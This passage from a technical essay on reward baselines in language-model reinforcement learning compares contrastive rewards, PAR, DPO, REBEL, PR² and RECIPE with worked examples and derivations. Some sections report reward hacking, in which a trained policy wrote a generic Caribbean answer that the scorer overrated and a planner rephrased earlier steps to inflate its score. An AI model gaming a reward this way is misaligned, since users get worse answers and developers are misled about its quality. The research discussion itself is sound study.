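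$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)-r(\bar y)\big] = (1-c_0-c_1)(q-\bar q).$$

This is zero when the two models are the same, as it should be. The factor $1-c_0-c_1$ remains, but it already multiplies $q$ in the policy's ordinary average score. An unreliable scorer therefore weakens the training signal with or without a baseline, so the first two benefits don't come from the subtraction. The claimed adjustment for difficulty disappears, but this matters little because Shen and colleagues found in their tests that contrastive rewards helped most on questions where the starting model had scored badly.

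### Rescaling the reward

The published method includes a further step that makes its results harder to interpret. The version of PPO that Shen and colleagues started from divides rewards by a running standard deviation. They found that this standard deviation kept growing during training, which shrank the rewards and slowed learning, so they removed the division. But subtracting a baseline also leaves smaller rewards, which they compare to lowering the learning rate. They therefore multiplied the contrastive reward by

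$$\kappa = \frac{\text{running mean of } r}{\text{running mean of } r_{\text{con}}}.$$

If ordinary scores average 6 and contrastive rewards average 1, $\kappa$ is 6. Multiplying by $\kappa$ restores the average reward, but it also makes the differences between answers six times as large without changing the KL penalty. Maximising $\kappa\, r_{\text{con}} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ leads to the same policy as maximising $r_{\text{con}} - (\beta/\kappa)\,\mathrm{KL}$. With Shen and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.05, a $\kappa$ of 6 lowers the penalty's effective weight to about 0.008. A policy trained this way can move further from the starting model than one trained with ordinary PPO and the same $\beta$, and some of its advantage may come from that.

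The ratio is also unstable early in training. The policy begins as a copy of the starting model, so the average contrastive reward is close to zero and $\kappa$ can be very large. If that average is slightly negative while ordinary scores are positive, $\kappa$ is negative and training favours the worse answers. Shen and colleagues don't mention a safeguard against this.

### Results against fine-tuning, DPO and PPO

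Shen and colleagues trained Llama 7B, an open model from Meta, on two sets of conversations and one set of Reddit posts to summarise. They compared contrastive rewards with supervised fine-tuning alone, PPO on the ordinary score, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on human comparisons without a scorer. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the contrastive model won minus the percentage it lost. The first number in each cell is from the human-assisted evaluation and the second is from GPT-4 alone.

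| Test questions | Lead over fine-tuning | Lead over DPO | Lead over PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic conversations, harmlessness | 53.9 / 50.1 | 11.8 / 6.9 | 17.7 / 11.0 |
| Anthropic conversations, helpfulness | 45.1 / 34.3 | 58.8 / 26.5 | 23.0 / 9.8 |
| OpenAI summaries | 29.0 / 58.0 | 23.0 / 18.0 | 28.0 / 27.0 |
| PKU safety conversations | 12.7 / 19.0 | 2.3 / 6.7 | 6.1 / 7.1 |

The contrastive model leads in every cell. Its average lead over PPO is 19 points when people helped judge and 14 points when GPT-4 judged alone. These two evaluations overlap heavily, because both use GPT-4's judgements. GPT-4 judged each pair twice with the order swapped, and people voted only on pairs where it declared a tie or its two judgements differed.

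The samples were also small, with about 100 questions behind each of the first three rows, so the leads over PPO have a standard error of 5 to 9 points. The lead of 9.8 on helpfulness could therefore be luck, though it would be surprising if all the leads were. The published numbers are also inconsistent in places. The outcomes for summaries against PPO add up to 103%, and a second table in the paper gives helpfulness figures that imply a lead over PPO of 18.5 instead of 23.0.

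Two outside scorers, UltraRM-13B and PairRM, compared the same methods on 500 questions for each set of conversations and 200 for the summaries. This table shows the percentage of comparisons the contrastive model won, with UltraRM first and PairRM second.

| Test questions | Against fine-tuning | Against DPO | Against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic conversations | 74.8 / 71.8 | 75.2 / 70.5 | 54.4 / 77.2 |
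| OpenAI summaries | 97.5 / 71.3 | 80.0 / 68.3 | 74.0 / 75.5 |
| PKU safety conversations | 65.8 / 72.0 | 66.8 / 70.3 | 51.8 / 76.3 |

Contrastive rewards barely beat PPO on conversations when UltraRM scores the answers. When PairRM scores them, contrastive rewards beat PPO by more than they beat the fine-tuned model that PPO started from, which suggests that PPO had made the model worse. UltraRM's scores suggest that PPO had improved it, since PPO's answers on the Anthropic conversations averaged 8.20 and the fine-tuned model's averaged 6.33. The size of the improvement over PPO evidently depends heavily on which model scores the answers.

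A further test used Mistral-7B. The contrastive model scored 6.90 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, and PPO scored 6.88. The difference was larger on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, which succeeded 4.3% of the time against the contrastive model and 11.6% against PPO.

Together, the trials give fairly good evidence that the whole method beats Shen and colleagues' version of PPO. They don't separate the effect of the subtraction from that of the rescaling, and none of them tested answers tailored to particular users.

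### Turning the comparison into a win probability

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, also compare each answer with reference answers from the starting model, but they pass the differences through the sigmoid function. They call the method Preference As Reward (PAR). With $M$ reference answers, the reward is

$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\bar y_m)\big).$$

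Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each term is the scorer's estimate of the chance that the new answer beats one reference answer. The average of these terms estimates the new answer's win rate against the starting model. An answer as good as the references gets a reward of 0.5, and the reward can't exceed 1.

The upper limit is meant to discourage reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without writing better answers. Fu and colleagues give the example of a user who asked how the price of a Caribbean trip compares with that of a trip to Las Vegas. A model trained on the raw score praised the Caribbean's beaches and hotels at length and never compared the prices. The model learned to write this answer, which is generic in a sense, because the scorer rated it too highly.

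With plain subtraction, every extra point of score adds the same amount to the reward. Under PAR, moving from level with the reference answer to one point ahead raises the reward by 0.23, while moving from five points ahead to six raises it by only 0.004. This helps because high scores are the least trustworthy. Fu and colleagues compared the scorer's estimated win probabilities with judgments from a separate language model, DeepSeek-V3. The two rose together at first, but the relationship weakened once the estimate passed about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 1.4 points. Any further lead adds at most 0.2 to PAR's reward.

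The limit also helps PPO's value model, which learns by minimising squared errors and so is sensitive to extreme rewards. Fu and colleagues prove that the variance of the return (the discounted sum of rewards that the value model predicts) is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. They set $\gamma$ to 0.999, so the bound is a million, which is too loose to explain much. The simpler fact that a reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25 supports their case better.

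In their main trial, they trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3 then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 instruction set, and the results were adjusted for answer length.

| Reward | Win rate against the starting model | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
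| Log-sigmoid of the lead over a strong reference score | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Average of several scorers' parameters (WARM) | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 (Minmax) | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Four other methods, including clipping the score and standardising it, won almost no comparisons. Training on the raw score failed badly here, so the table mostly shows which methods prevent a collapse. Minmax uses no reference answer and comes within four points of PAR, which suggests that limiting the reward matters more than comparing it with a reference. The log-sigmoid has an upper limit but no lower one, so very bad answers can still produce very negative rewards, and it finished below the starting model.

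There is some evidence that the reference answer also matters. In a second pass through the data, the win rates of Minmax and WARM fell while PAR's held up. A sigmoid of the raw score, with nothing subtracted, did much worse than PAR. This makes sense because the sigmoid is steep only near zero, and subtracting a reference score puts the reward there at the start of training. One reference answer worked about as well as ten. Fu and colleagues didn't compare PAR with Shen and colleagues' plain subtraction, so we can't tell from their trial how much the sigmoid adds to it.

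The benefit varied when Fu and colleagues moved to a dataset of helpful conversations and four base models, with another language model, GPT-5-nano, as judge. Under PPO, training on the raw score collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, while PAR remained stable. On Qwen3-4B neither version collapsed, and there was little to choose between them. The effect was smaller with GRPO. On Llama3.1-8B, PAR finished with a win rate of 62% against 52% for the raw score, but on Qwen3-4B the raw score won, by 84% to 81%. DPO reached 74% on Llama3.1-8B, ahead of both. (Two of the authors also judged 200 of the PPO comparisons on Gemma2-2B themselves and gave PAR win rates of 70% and 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%.)

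Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR does less for GRPO because GRPO has no value model to stabilise. Group normalisation is probably another reason. If PAR's sigmoid squeezes a group's rewards close together, dividing by their standard deviation spreads them out again. In a group of only two answers, the better one gets the same advantage with or without the sigmoid.

They also acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best model obtained during a run. Its main advantage is that the model stays good for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less.

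PAR gives a generic answer the same reward as a tailored one if their scores are equal. Ana's general list and her tailored answer had the same rubric score, so PAR would reward them equally, whichever reference answers it used. When a generic answer scores highly because of the scorer's mistakes, as the Caribbean one did, PAR can discourage it only by reducing the extra reward for reaching the very highest scores.

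### Other methods that train on differences

Several better-known methods also learn from the difference between two answers. In some, the comparison answer is only used to calculate a number, while in others the model also learns to write that answer more or less often.

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, begins with the penalised objective from standard RLHF. The best policy under that objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. One can turn this around and work out the score from the policy, except for a term that depends only on the question. That term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two answers:

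$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

DPO puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on people's choices. The reference model therefore supplies probabilities for the two answers and doesn't have to write either of them.

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, use the same cancellation but keep the scorer. At each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes an answer $y$, and a second answer $y'$ comes either from the same policy or from a fixed dataset. Training then minimises

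$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right]-\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]\right)^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. With $\eta = 1$, if $y$ scores one point more than $y'$, the target is to multiply the odds of $y$ over $y'$ by about 2.7. Gao and colleagues report that this matched or beat PPO and DPO, with less machinery than PPO needs.

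Pairwise PPO, from Wu and colleagues, starts with the ordinary policy gradient and uses the policy's average score as the baseline. Estimating that average from a second sampled answer, then letting the two answers swap roles, gives

$$\nabla J = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\,\nabla\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)}\Big].$$

The full algorithm adds weights for answers sampled from a slightly older policy and clips large updates, as PPO does. Training uses only the difference in scores, so an arbitrary constant added to every score no longer matters.

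The leave-one-out baseline extends this to larger groups. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes the version in common use, in which each of $k$ sampled answers has the advantage

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j.$$

With two answers, this produces exactly the pairwise gradient above. With $k$ answers, each answer's advantage is $k/(k-1)$ times its lead over the group's average reward, so the method closely resembles GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Each answer is left out of its own baseline because, as *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains, the estimate is unbiased if the baseline is independent of that answer. *Back to Basics* found this baseline much more effective than a running average of past rewards, though it requires more sampling. It is still used to train models to reason, for instance in *Soft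 Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025).

Self-critical training, which Rennie and colleagues introduced for image captioning in 2017, takes the baseline from a single answer $\hat y$, which the policy writes by choosing the most probable token at every step:

$$A(y) = r(x,y) - r(x,\hat y).$$

This is the closest of these methods to Shen and colleagues' contrastive reward, but its $\hat y$ comes from the current policy, so the standard rises as the policy improves.

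| Method | What is differenced | Comparison answer | Trained on too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive rewards | Scores | Average of several from the starting model | No |
| PAR | Scores, then a sigmoid | One or more from the starting model | No |
| Self-critical training | Scores | The policy's most probable answer, token by token | No |
| Leave-one-out | Scores | The other answers in the group | Yes |
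| Pairwise PPO | Scores | A second answer from the policy | Yes |
| REBEL | Scores and log-ratios | One from the policy or a dataset | Yes |
| DPO | Log-ratios | The answer a person rejected | Yes |

A method that trains on the comparison answer directly lowers the probability of a generic answer that loses to a tailored one. IAP uses its intent-free answer only for its score and as a text to differ from, so training makes similar answers less likely only when the policy itself writes them. If REBEL's fixed dataset consisted of intent-free answers, its loss would reduce their probability relative to any better-scoring answer from the policy.

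When two answers get equal scores, the methods that use a scorer still can't learn which is better. In pairwise PPO a tie produces no update, and in REBEL the target is to leave the odds unchanged. DPO can avoid the problem because a person reads both answers and chooses one. If that person is Ana, she can choose the tailored answer for reasons a rubric would miss, but if the choices come from a crowd, DPO trains the model toward the crowd's average taste.

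### Rewarding the gain from one ingredient

Some recent methods are closer to IAP in approach. They remove one step in answering, such as reasoning or document search, and reward the policy for what that step adds.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, apply this to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. The model writes a short thought $c$ before predicting the next token $x_t$ from the preceding text $x_{<t}$. Its reward is

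$$r(c) = \log p(x_t\mid x_{<t},c) - \log \bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\bar p$ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without a thought. If the thought doubles the probability of the correct token, the reward is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. After each update, the copy moves 0.1% of the way towards the current model. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that a frozen copy would fall too far behind, while one with no lag would push the reward towards zero and invite degenerate strategies.

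Qwen3-1.7B averaged 36.0% on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks after RLP, compared with 30.3% before it and 30.9% after ordinary pretraining on the same amount of text. After all three versions received the same further training, the RLP version averaged 42.5%, compared with 39.3% and 39.9% for the other two. But the no-thought baseline probably contributed little to these gains. RLP samples 16 thoughts at each position and computes each one's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward. All 16 rewards include the same baseline term, so the subtraction cancels it. The model learns which thoughts help most, and it would learn the same thing without the slow copy.

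*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a related reward on questions with known answers. After the policy has reasoned about a question, the method replaces the policy's answer with the correct one and averages the probabilities that the policy gives to the correct answer's tokens. Let $p$ be this average, and let $p_0$ be the same average with no reasoning. The reward is $p - p_0$, or zero if that is negative.

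That exception gives the baseline an effect. Suppose $p_0$ is 0.5 and four attempts reach 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their rewards are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, so training no longer favors the second attempt over the first. IAP's shortfall instead makes differences below the baseline count for more. Yu and colleagues report that when they used $p$ alone, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 52.7% on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, and from 56.5% to 54.1% on the mathematics benchmark Minerva. Using $p$ alone removes both the subtraction and the cut-off at zero, so removing the subtraction may not explain the drops by itself.

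Both of these rewards use the same baseline for every attempt at a question. They resemble rewards with an answer-dependent baseline because they score one text with and without one part of the context, but that text is the correct answer or the next token of a document, which stays the same whatever the policy wrote. If a reward scored the policy's answer to Ana with and without her intent, the baseline would depend on that answer.

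Retrieval offers a more literal parallel to IAP, since there the comparison is between two complete answers. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, train one language model to search for documents, which it passes to a second, frozen model that writes the answer. The reward, "Gain Beyond RAG" (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation), is the accuracy of that answer minus the accuracy of the answer the second model writes from the top three results for the original question:

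$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with the trained search} - \text{accuracy with the simple search}.$$

The frozen model writes both answers, so any difference between them must come from the documents or from chance. In IAP, the difference can also reflect the models themselves, because the two answers come from models that diverge during training.

The s3 system answered 58.9% of questions correctly on average across six benchmarks when Claude 3 Haiku wrote the answers. The simple search reached 51.1%, and a rival search model trained on about 70 times as many examples reached 57.8%. Jiang and colleagues computed the baseline accuracy in advance and kept only the questions on which it was zero, which cut the pool from about 170,000 questions to 70,000. The gain on every training question was therefore equal to the accuracy of the new answer, and the baseline affected training through the choice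 of questions.

Developers could use intent-free answers in the same way on LaMP-QA. They could score the starting model's intent-free answers once, drop the questions where those answers already cover most of the user's rubric, and train on the rest with the ordinary rubric score. This would concentrate training on questions where the intent-free answer leaves out something the user wanted, but it would not break ties between generic and tailored answers.

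## The objection that a fixed baseline cannot change what is learned

The no-thought baseline in RLP cancelled out in training because it lowered all 16 rewards by the same amount. An intent-free score can cancel out in the same way. If the intent-free answer to Ana's question scores 0.5, subtracting that score lowers the rewards for the general list and the tailored answer by 0.5 each, so the gap between them doesn't change.

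This is hardly controversial in reinforcement learning, where baselines of this kind are popular because they don't change the goal of training. But on both of the views above, the comparison does change what the model learns. Three short derivations show when it can't, and which assumptions a designer has to break so that it can.

A baseline is "fixed" here if it is set per question and the policy's own answers do not influence it. It can differ between questions, and it can be random, as when the reference model writes a new intent-free answer at each step.

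### Three derivations

Suppose the policy writes five answers to Ana's question, which score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the intent-free answer scores 0.5.

We can start with the policy gradient, which multiplies $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ by $r(x,y) - b(x)$. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$, the baseline's part of the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[b(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = b(x)\sum_y \nabla\pi(y\mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y\mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

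The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so no update can lower all of them at once. If a policy writes only two answers, the list with probability $p$ and the comparison with probability $1-p$, and its one parameter is the log-odds of the list, then $\nabla\log\pi$ is $1-p$ for the list and $-p$ for the comparison. Weighting each gradient by its answer's probability and adding them gives $p(1-p) - (1-p)p = 0$.

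Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove the same result token by token in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Their baseline can depend on the text written so far, but not on the next token.

If the baseline depends on the answer, $b$ can't come outside the sum, and the expression equals $\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[b(x,y)]$ instead of zero (assuming that $b$ doesn't depend on the policy's parameters). The baseline then acts as a second reward with a minus sign, so training pushes the average of $b$ down as well as the average score up.

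Under group normalisation the result is stronger. Subtracting $b$ from every score lowers the group's mean by $b$ and leaves its standard deviation alone, so

$$\frac{(r_i-b)-\big(\mathrm{mean}(r)-b\big)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} = A_i.$$

Ana's five scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives advantages of −1.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.5. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 changes the rewards to −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Their mean is now zero, but their standard deviation is still 0.2, so the advantages are the same. They would also be the same with a baseline of 0.1 or 0.9. This result holds for every group, whereas the policy-gradient result holds only on average over many samples. The leave-one-out baseline and pairwise PPO also cancel a fixed baseline, because they use only differences between scores.

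The last derivation doesn't depend on the training algorithm at all. It looks at the policy that maximises the penalised objective, from which DPO also starts. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes it as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

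To see why, replace $r$ in the objective with $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$, which is the same formula solved for the score. For each question, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't involve the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. Subtracting $b(x)$ from every score multiplies both $\exp(r/\beta)$ and $Z(x)$ by $\exp(-b/\beta)$, so the factor cancels in $\pi^*$.

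Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model writes only Ana's five answers, each equally often. The optimal policy writes the best answer 83% of the time and the worst 0.2% of the time, with or without the baseline. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states the general result as a lemma that two rewards have the same optimal policy if they differ only by a function of the question. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves a matching lemma for training that rewards varied output instead of using the KL penalty.

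### What a fixed baseline can still do

A fixed baseline can change how noisy the gradient estimates are. If $\nabla\log\pi$ is about equally large for every answer, the noise depends on the average of $(r-b)^2$. For Ana's scores, this average is 0.29 with no baseline, 0.04 with a baseline of 0.5, and 0.29 again with a baseline of 1, so a badly chosen baseline may not reduce the noise at all.

An algorithm with no other baseline could therefore learn faster by using an intent-free score as one. The score should be a good baseline at the start of training, because the policy and the reference model still write similar answers, but it becomes a worse one as the policy improves and the reference model stays frozen. GRPO gains nothing from the score at any stage, because it already uses the group's mean as its baseline.

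Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Beyond variance reduction* that noise doesn't fully explain how a baseline affects learning. They studied bandits, problems where the learner repeatedly picks one of a few actions and sees its reward. In one of these, the three actions give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They trained with natural policy gradient, which in this setting divides the update for an action by the action's probability. They compared two baselines, one 0.5 above and one 0.5 below the value that minimises noise, so that both produced the same amount of noise.

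With the low baseline, policies quickly settled on a single action, and some settled on the one with a reward of 0.7. With the high baseline, all 15 runs reached the best action, though sometimes slowly. This is because a low baseline makes most multipliers positive, so whatever the learner tries becomes more likely, while a high baseline makes most of them negative, so the learner keeps moving away from what it just tried. In a two-action problem with a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs got stuck on the worse action, depending on the step size.

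*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for the same algorithm. The noise in the algorithm's gradient estimates has no upper limit with or without a baseline, and a baseline equal to the policy's expected reward helps mainly by making the updates less aggressive.

So a fixed baseline can affect where a finite training run ends up, even though the best policy stays the same. It's unclear how far this carries over from three actions to the enormous number of answers a language model can write. This effect also isn't the mechanism that Amirizaniani and colleagues have in mind for IAP, because a high baseline discourages whatever the policy has just written, whether generic or tailored.

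### PR² as a test case

IAP mixes its intent-free score with a similarity term. PR² (Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning) uses the score alone, so it tests the objection more directly. Amirizaniani and colleagues published it in February 2026, three months before IAP.

PR² trains a model to search a user's profile while it reasons. The model receives the question but not the narrative. It reasons, writes a search query, gets the three best matches from the user's earlier posts, and can repeat these steps before answering. In one example, a user asks how many papers a postdoc should expect to publish. The model searches for the user's field and institution, finds earlier questions about careers for mathematics PhDs, and answers that one or two papers a year is common in mathematics.

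The policy writes five answers to each question in this way. The frozen reference model also answers the question, without any search, and the judge scores this non-personalised answer against the same rubric. Amirizaniani and colleagues included the non-personalised answer because earlier work had found that personalisation often fails to help and sometimes makes answers worse. They want the policy to search the profile only when doing so produces a better answer.

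They trained three models for 200 steps and tested them on LaMP-QA. The table gives average rubric scores. "Simple retrieval" adds matching posts to the prompt of an untrained model. Search-R1 is a reinforcement learning system that combines reasoning with search. PrLM is IAP's other predecessor.

| Model | No personalisation | Simple retrieval | Search-R1 | PrLM | PR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
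| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.336 | 0.359 | 0.441 | 0.442 | 0.481 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.393 | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.526 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.375 | 0.370 | 0.451 | 0.446 | 0.495 |

PR² beats the best alternative on every model by 0.04 to 0.06 (9% to 12% relative), and it ranks first in all three domains on each model. On Gemma, simple retrieval did slightly worse than no personalisation, which supports the worry behind the baseline.

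These results are good evidence that PR² works as a whole. The role of the baseline is less clear, because of how it enters the advantage. With $r_{\text{np}}$ for the score of the non-personalised answer, the printed formula is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - r_{\text{np}} - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_5)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_5)}.$$

This formula subtracts both the baseline and the mean of the original scores. For Ana's five answers, both are 0.5, so the advantages are −4, −3, −2.5, −2 and −1. Because all of them are negative, training lowers the probability of even the best answer. An answer here would need to score above 1, the rubric's maximum, to get a positive advantage.

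In general, the formula lowers every ordinary advantage by $r_{\text{np}}/\mathrm{std}(r)$. The differences between the advantages don't change, and by the first derivation a constant shift has no effect on average. But this shift isn't quite constant, because the standard deviation depends on the answers in the group. Repeating the derivation for a whole group shows that the shift adds a multiple of $-r_{\text{np}}\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[1/\mathrm{std}(r)]$ to the expected gradient. Training therefore slightly favours spreading out the scores within each group, which has nothing to do with personalisation.

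Noise is a bigger concern. In Ana's case, the formula acts like a baseline of 1, and the average squared multiplier with that baseline was as large as with no baseline.

On average, the shift does not teach the policy when to search. Suppose all five answers in a group used Ana's profile and scored worse than the non-personalised answer. Ordinary GRPO has no evidence from this group that searching was the mistake. The shift pushes all five answers down, which would seem to discourage searching. But the policy will sometimes answer the same question without searching, and the shift pushes those answers down too, so the two effects cancel on average. The policy learns when to search from the ordinary comparison within groups where some answers used search and others didn't, which needs no baseline. Training on the non-personalised answer itself, so that its probability rises when it does well,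 would also help. In practice, all three models searched more often as training went on.

The code may not follow the printed formula. When all five answers tie, the standard deviation is zero, and programs commonly add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is 0.0001 and the baseline is 0.5, the printed formula would give each tied answer an advantage of −5,000, compared with zero in ordinary GRPO. Each question has only about seven possible scores, so ties can't be very rare. Updates of that size should disrupt training unless something else limits them, yet Amirizaniani and colleagues report that rewards rose steadily on all three models.

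The code may subtract the baseline first and then take the mean of the reduced scores, in which case the baseline has no effect. Or it may add the non-personalised score to the group as a sixth member. The paper's diagram and summary fit this second reading fairly well, since they describe both kinds of answer as part of the group calculation. Ana's best answer would then have an advantage of 1.64, or about 1.2 if the baseline scored 0.8 instead of 0.5. That would be a much smaller change than the printed formula makes. It matters which version the experiments used, because all three models scored lower without the baseline, and a baseline that cancels out can't explain that.

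### How a baseline can gain influence

The three derivations assume that training subtracts the same number from every answer's score and does not otherwise change the reward. Published methods depart from these assumptions in several ways.

The most direct way to change what is learned is to add a term that depends on the text of each answer, as IAP does with its similarity penalty. In the earlier example, this penalty put the tailored answer 0.04 ahead of a general list with the same rubric score. Under the penalised objective, that lead multiplies the optimal odds of the tailored answer over the list by $\exp(0.04/\beta)$. With IAP's $\beta$ of 0.001, this factor is $e^{40}$, so the list would practically disappear if training reached the optimum. Two hundred steps won't reach it, and group normalisation changes the objective somewhat, but when the KL penalty is this weak, a very small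 term can eventually determine which of two tied answers the model produces more often.

A fixed baseline can also change what is learned if the reward bends at the baseline, as IAP's shortfall does by using a maximum. If we leave out similarity and give the shortfall the same weight as the rubric score, Ana's five rewards become −0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Their advantages are −1.70, −0.39, 0.26, 0.59 and 1.24, which are in the same order as before but spaced differently. The answer that ties with the baseline now gets a push upwards, and the best answer gets a weaker push than it would with no baseline.

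The bend changes the advantages only when a group has answers on both sides of it. If all five answers beat the baseline, the shortfall is zero. If all five fall below it, every reward becomes $2R - R(\bar y)$, and group normalisation removes the factor of 2 and the constant. A baseline of 0.1 or 0.9 would therefore leave Ana's advantages unchanged. So the shortfall has the least effect where the policy is doing much better or much worse than the reference model.

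A sigmoid, as in PAR, bends the reward gradually, so it is almost a straight line over the range of a rubric score. Applying it to Ana's scores minus 0.5 changes no advantage by more than 0.01. It has a larger effect when a scorer's scores differ by several points.

*RECIPE* (Seminara, Furnari and Torresani, 2026) trains a model to watch the first part of a practical task, such as making a salad, and write the remaining steps. A scorer joins the steps so far to the proposed ones and measures how well the whole sequence matches narrations from 1.2 million instructional videos, giving an alignment score $A(y)$ between 0 and 1. The steps already taken may match a narration well on their own, so a policy could get a high score just by rephrasing them. *RECIPE* therefore computes the alignment $A_h$ of the earlier steps alone, called the history baseline.

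They point out themselves that subtracting a baseline leaves the policy unchanged if the baseline doesn't depend on the action. But their reward does more than subtract. It first measures progress as a share of the room for improvement,

$$\rho(y) = \frac{A(y)-A_h}{1-A_h},$$

and then applies a threshold $\tau$:

$$R(y) = \begin{cases} A(y) & \text{if } \rho(y)\ge\tau,\\[2pt] \mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha(\rho(y)-\tau),\,-1,\,0\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

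A plan that makes enough progress keeps its full alignment score. Any other plan gets zero or less, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the penalty grows. Suppose Ana's five scores were alignment scores, with a history baseline of 0.5, a threshold of 0.1 and an $\alpha$ of 1. The rewards would be −0.7, −0.3, −0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. The plans that originally scored 0.5 and 0.6 now differ by 0.7, the largest gap between neighbours, because only the second makes enough progress.

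Here are the advantages of the five answers under each reward.

| Reward | Score 0.2 | Score 0.4 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | −1.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Score minus baseline | −1.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| PR², as printed | −4.00 | −3.00 | −2.50 | −2.00 | −1.00 |
| IAP's shortfall | −1.70 | −0.39 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 1.24 |
| RECIPE's threshold | −1.36 | −0.64 | −0.29 | 0.96 | 1.32 |

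Seminara and colleagues tested their baseline on Qwen2.5-3B. Removing it cut accuracy from 39.2% to 33.4% on the kinds of data the model had trained on, and from 39.4% to 30.8% on three unfamiliar datasets. They attribute the drop to the policy rephrasing the history. The baseline can probably prevent this because of the threshold. RECIPE trains with GRPO, so a history score that is the same for every plan in a group would cancel if it were only subtracted. With the threshold, a plan that only repeats earlier steps makes no progress and gets a penalty. Removing only the threshold cut accuracy to 35.4% on the familiar kinds of data and 34.0% on the unfamiliar datasets.

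RECIPE's threshold, like IAP's shortfall and PAR's sigmoid, cannot give different rewards to answers with equal scores. Of the changes covered so far, only the similarity term can do that.

A baseline also does not cancel out when advantages are normalised over a whole batch of questions. Liu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning usually normalises this way, and that GRPO is unusual in normalising question by question. Suppose Ana's question shares a batch with a harder one, whose answers score 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The batch mean is 0.3. If that is the only baseline, training reinforces Ana's second-worst answer, which scored 0.4, and discourages the best answer to the harder question. First subtracting the intent-free scores, 0.5 for Ana's question and 0.1 for the harder one, would correct both mistakes. By the first derivation, these mistakes roughly average out over many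 samples, so the gain is again mostly a reduction in noise, but it could be large.

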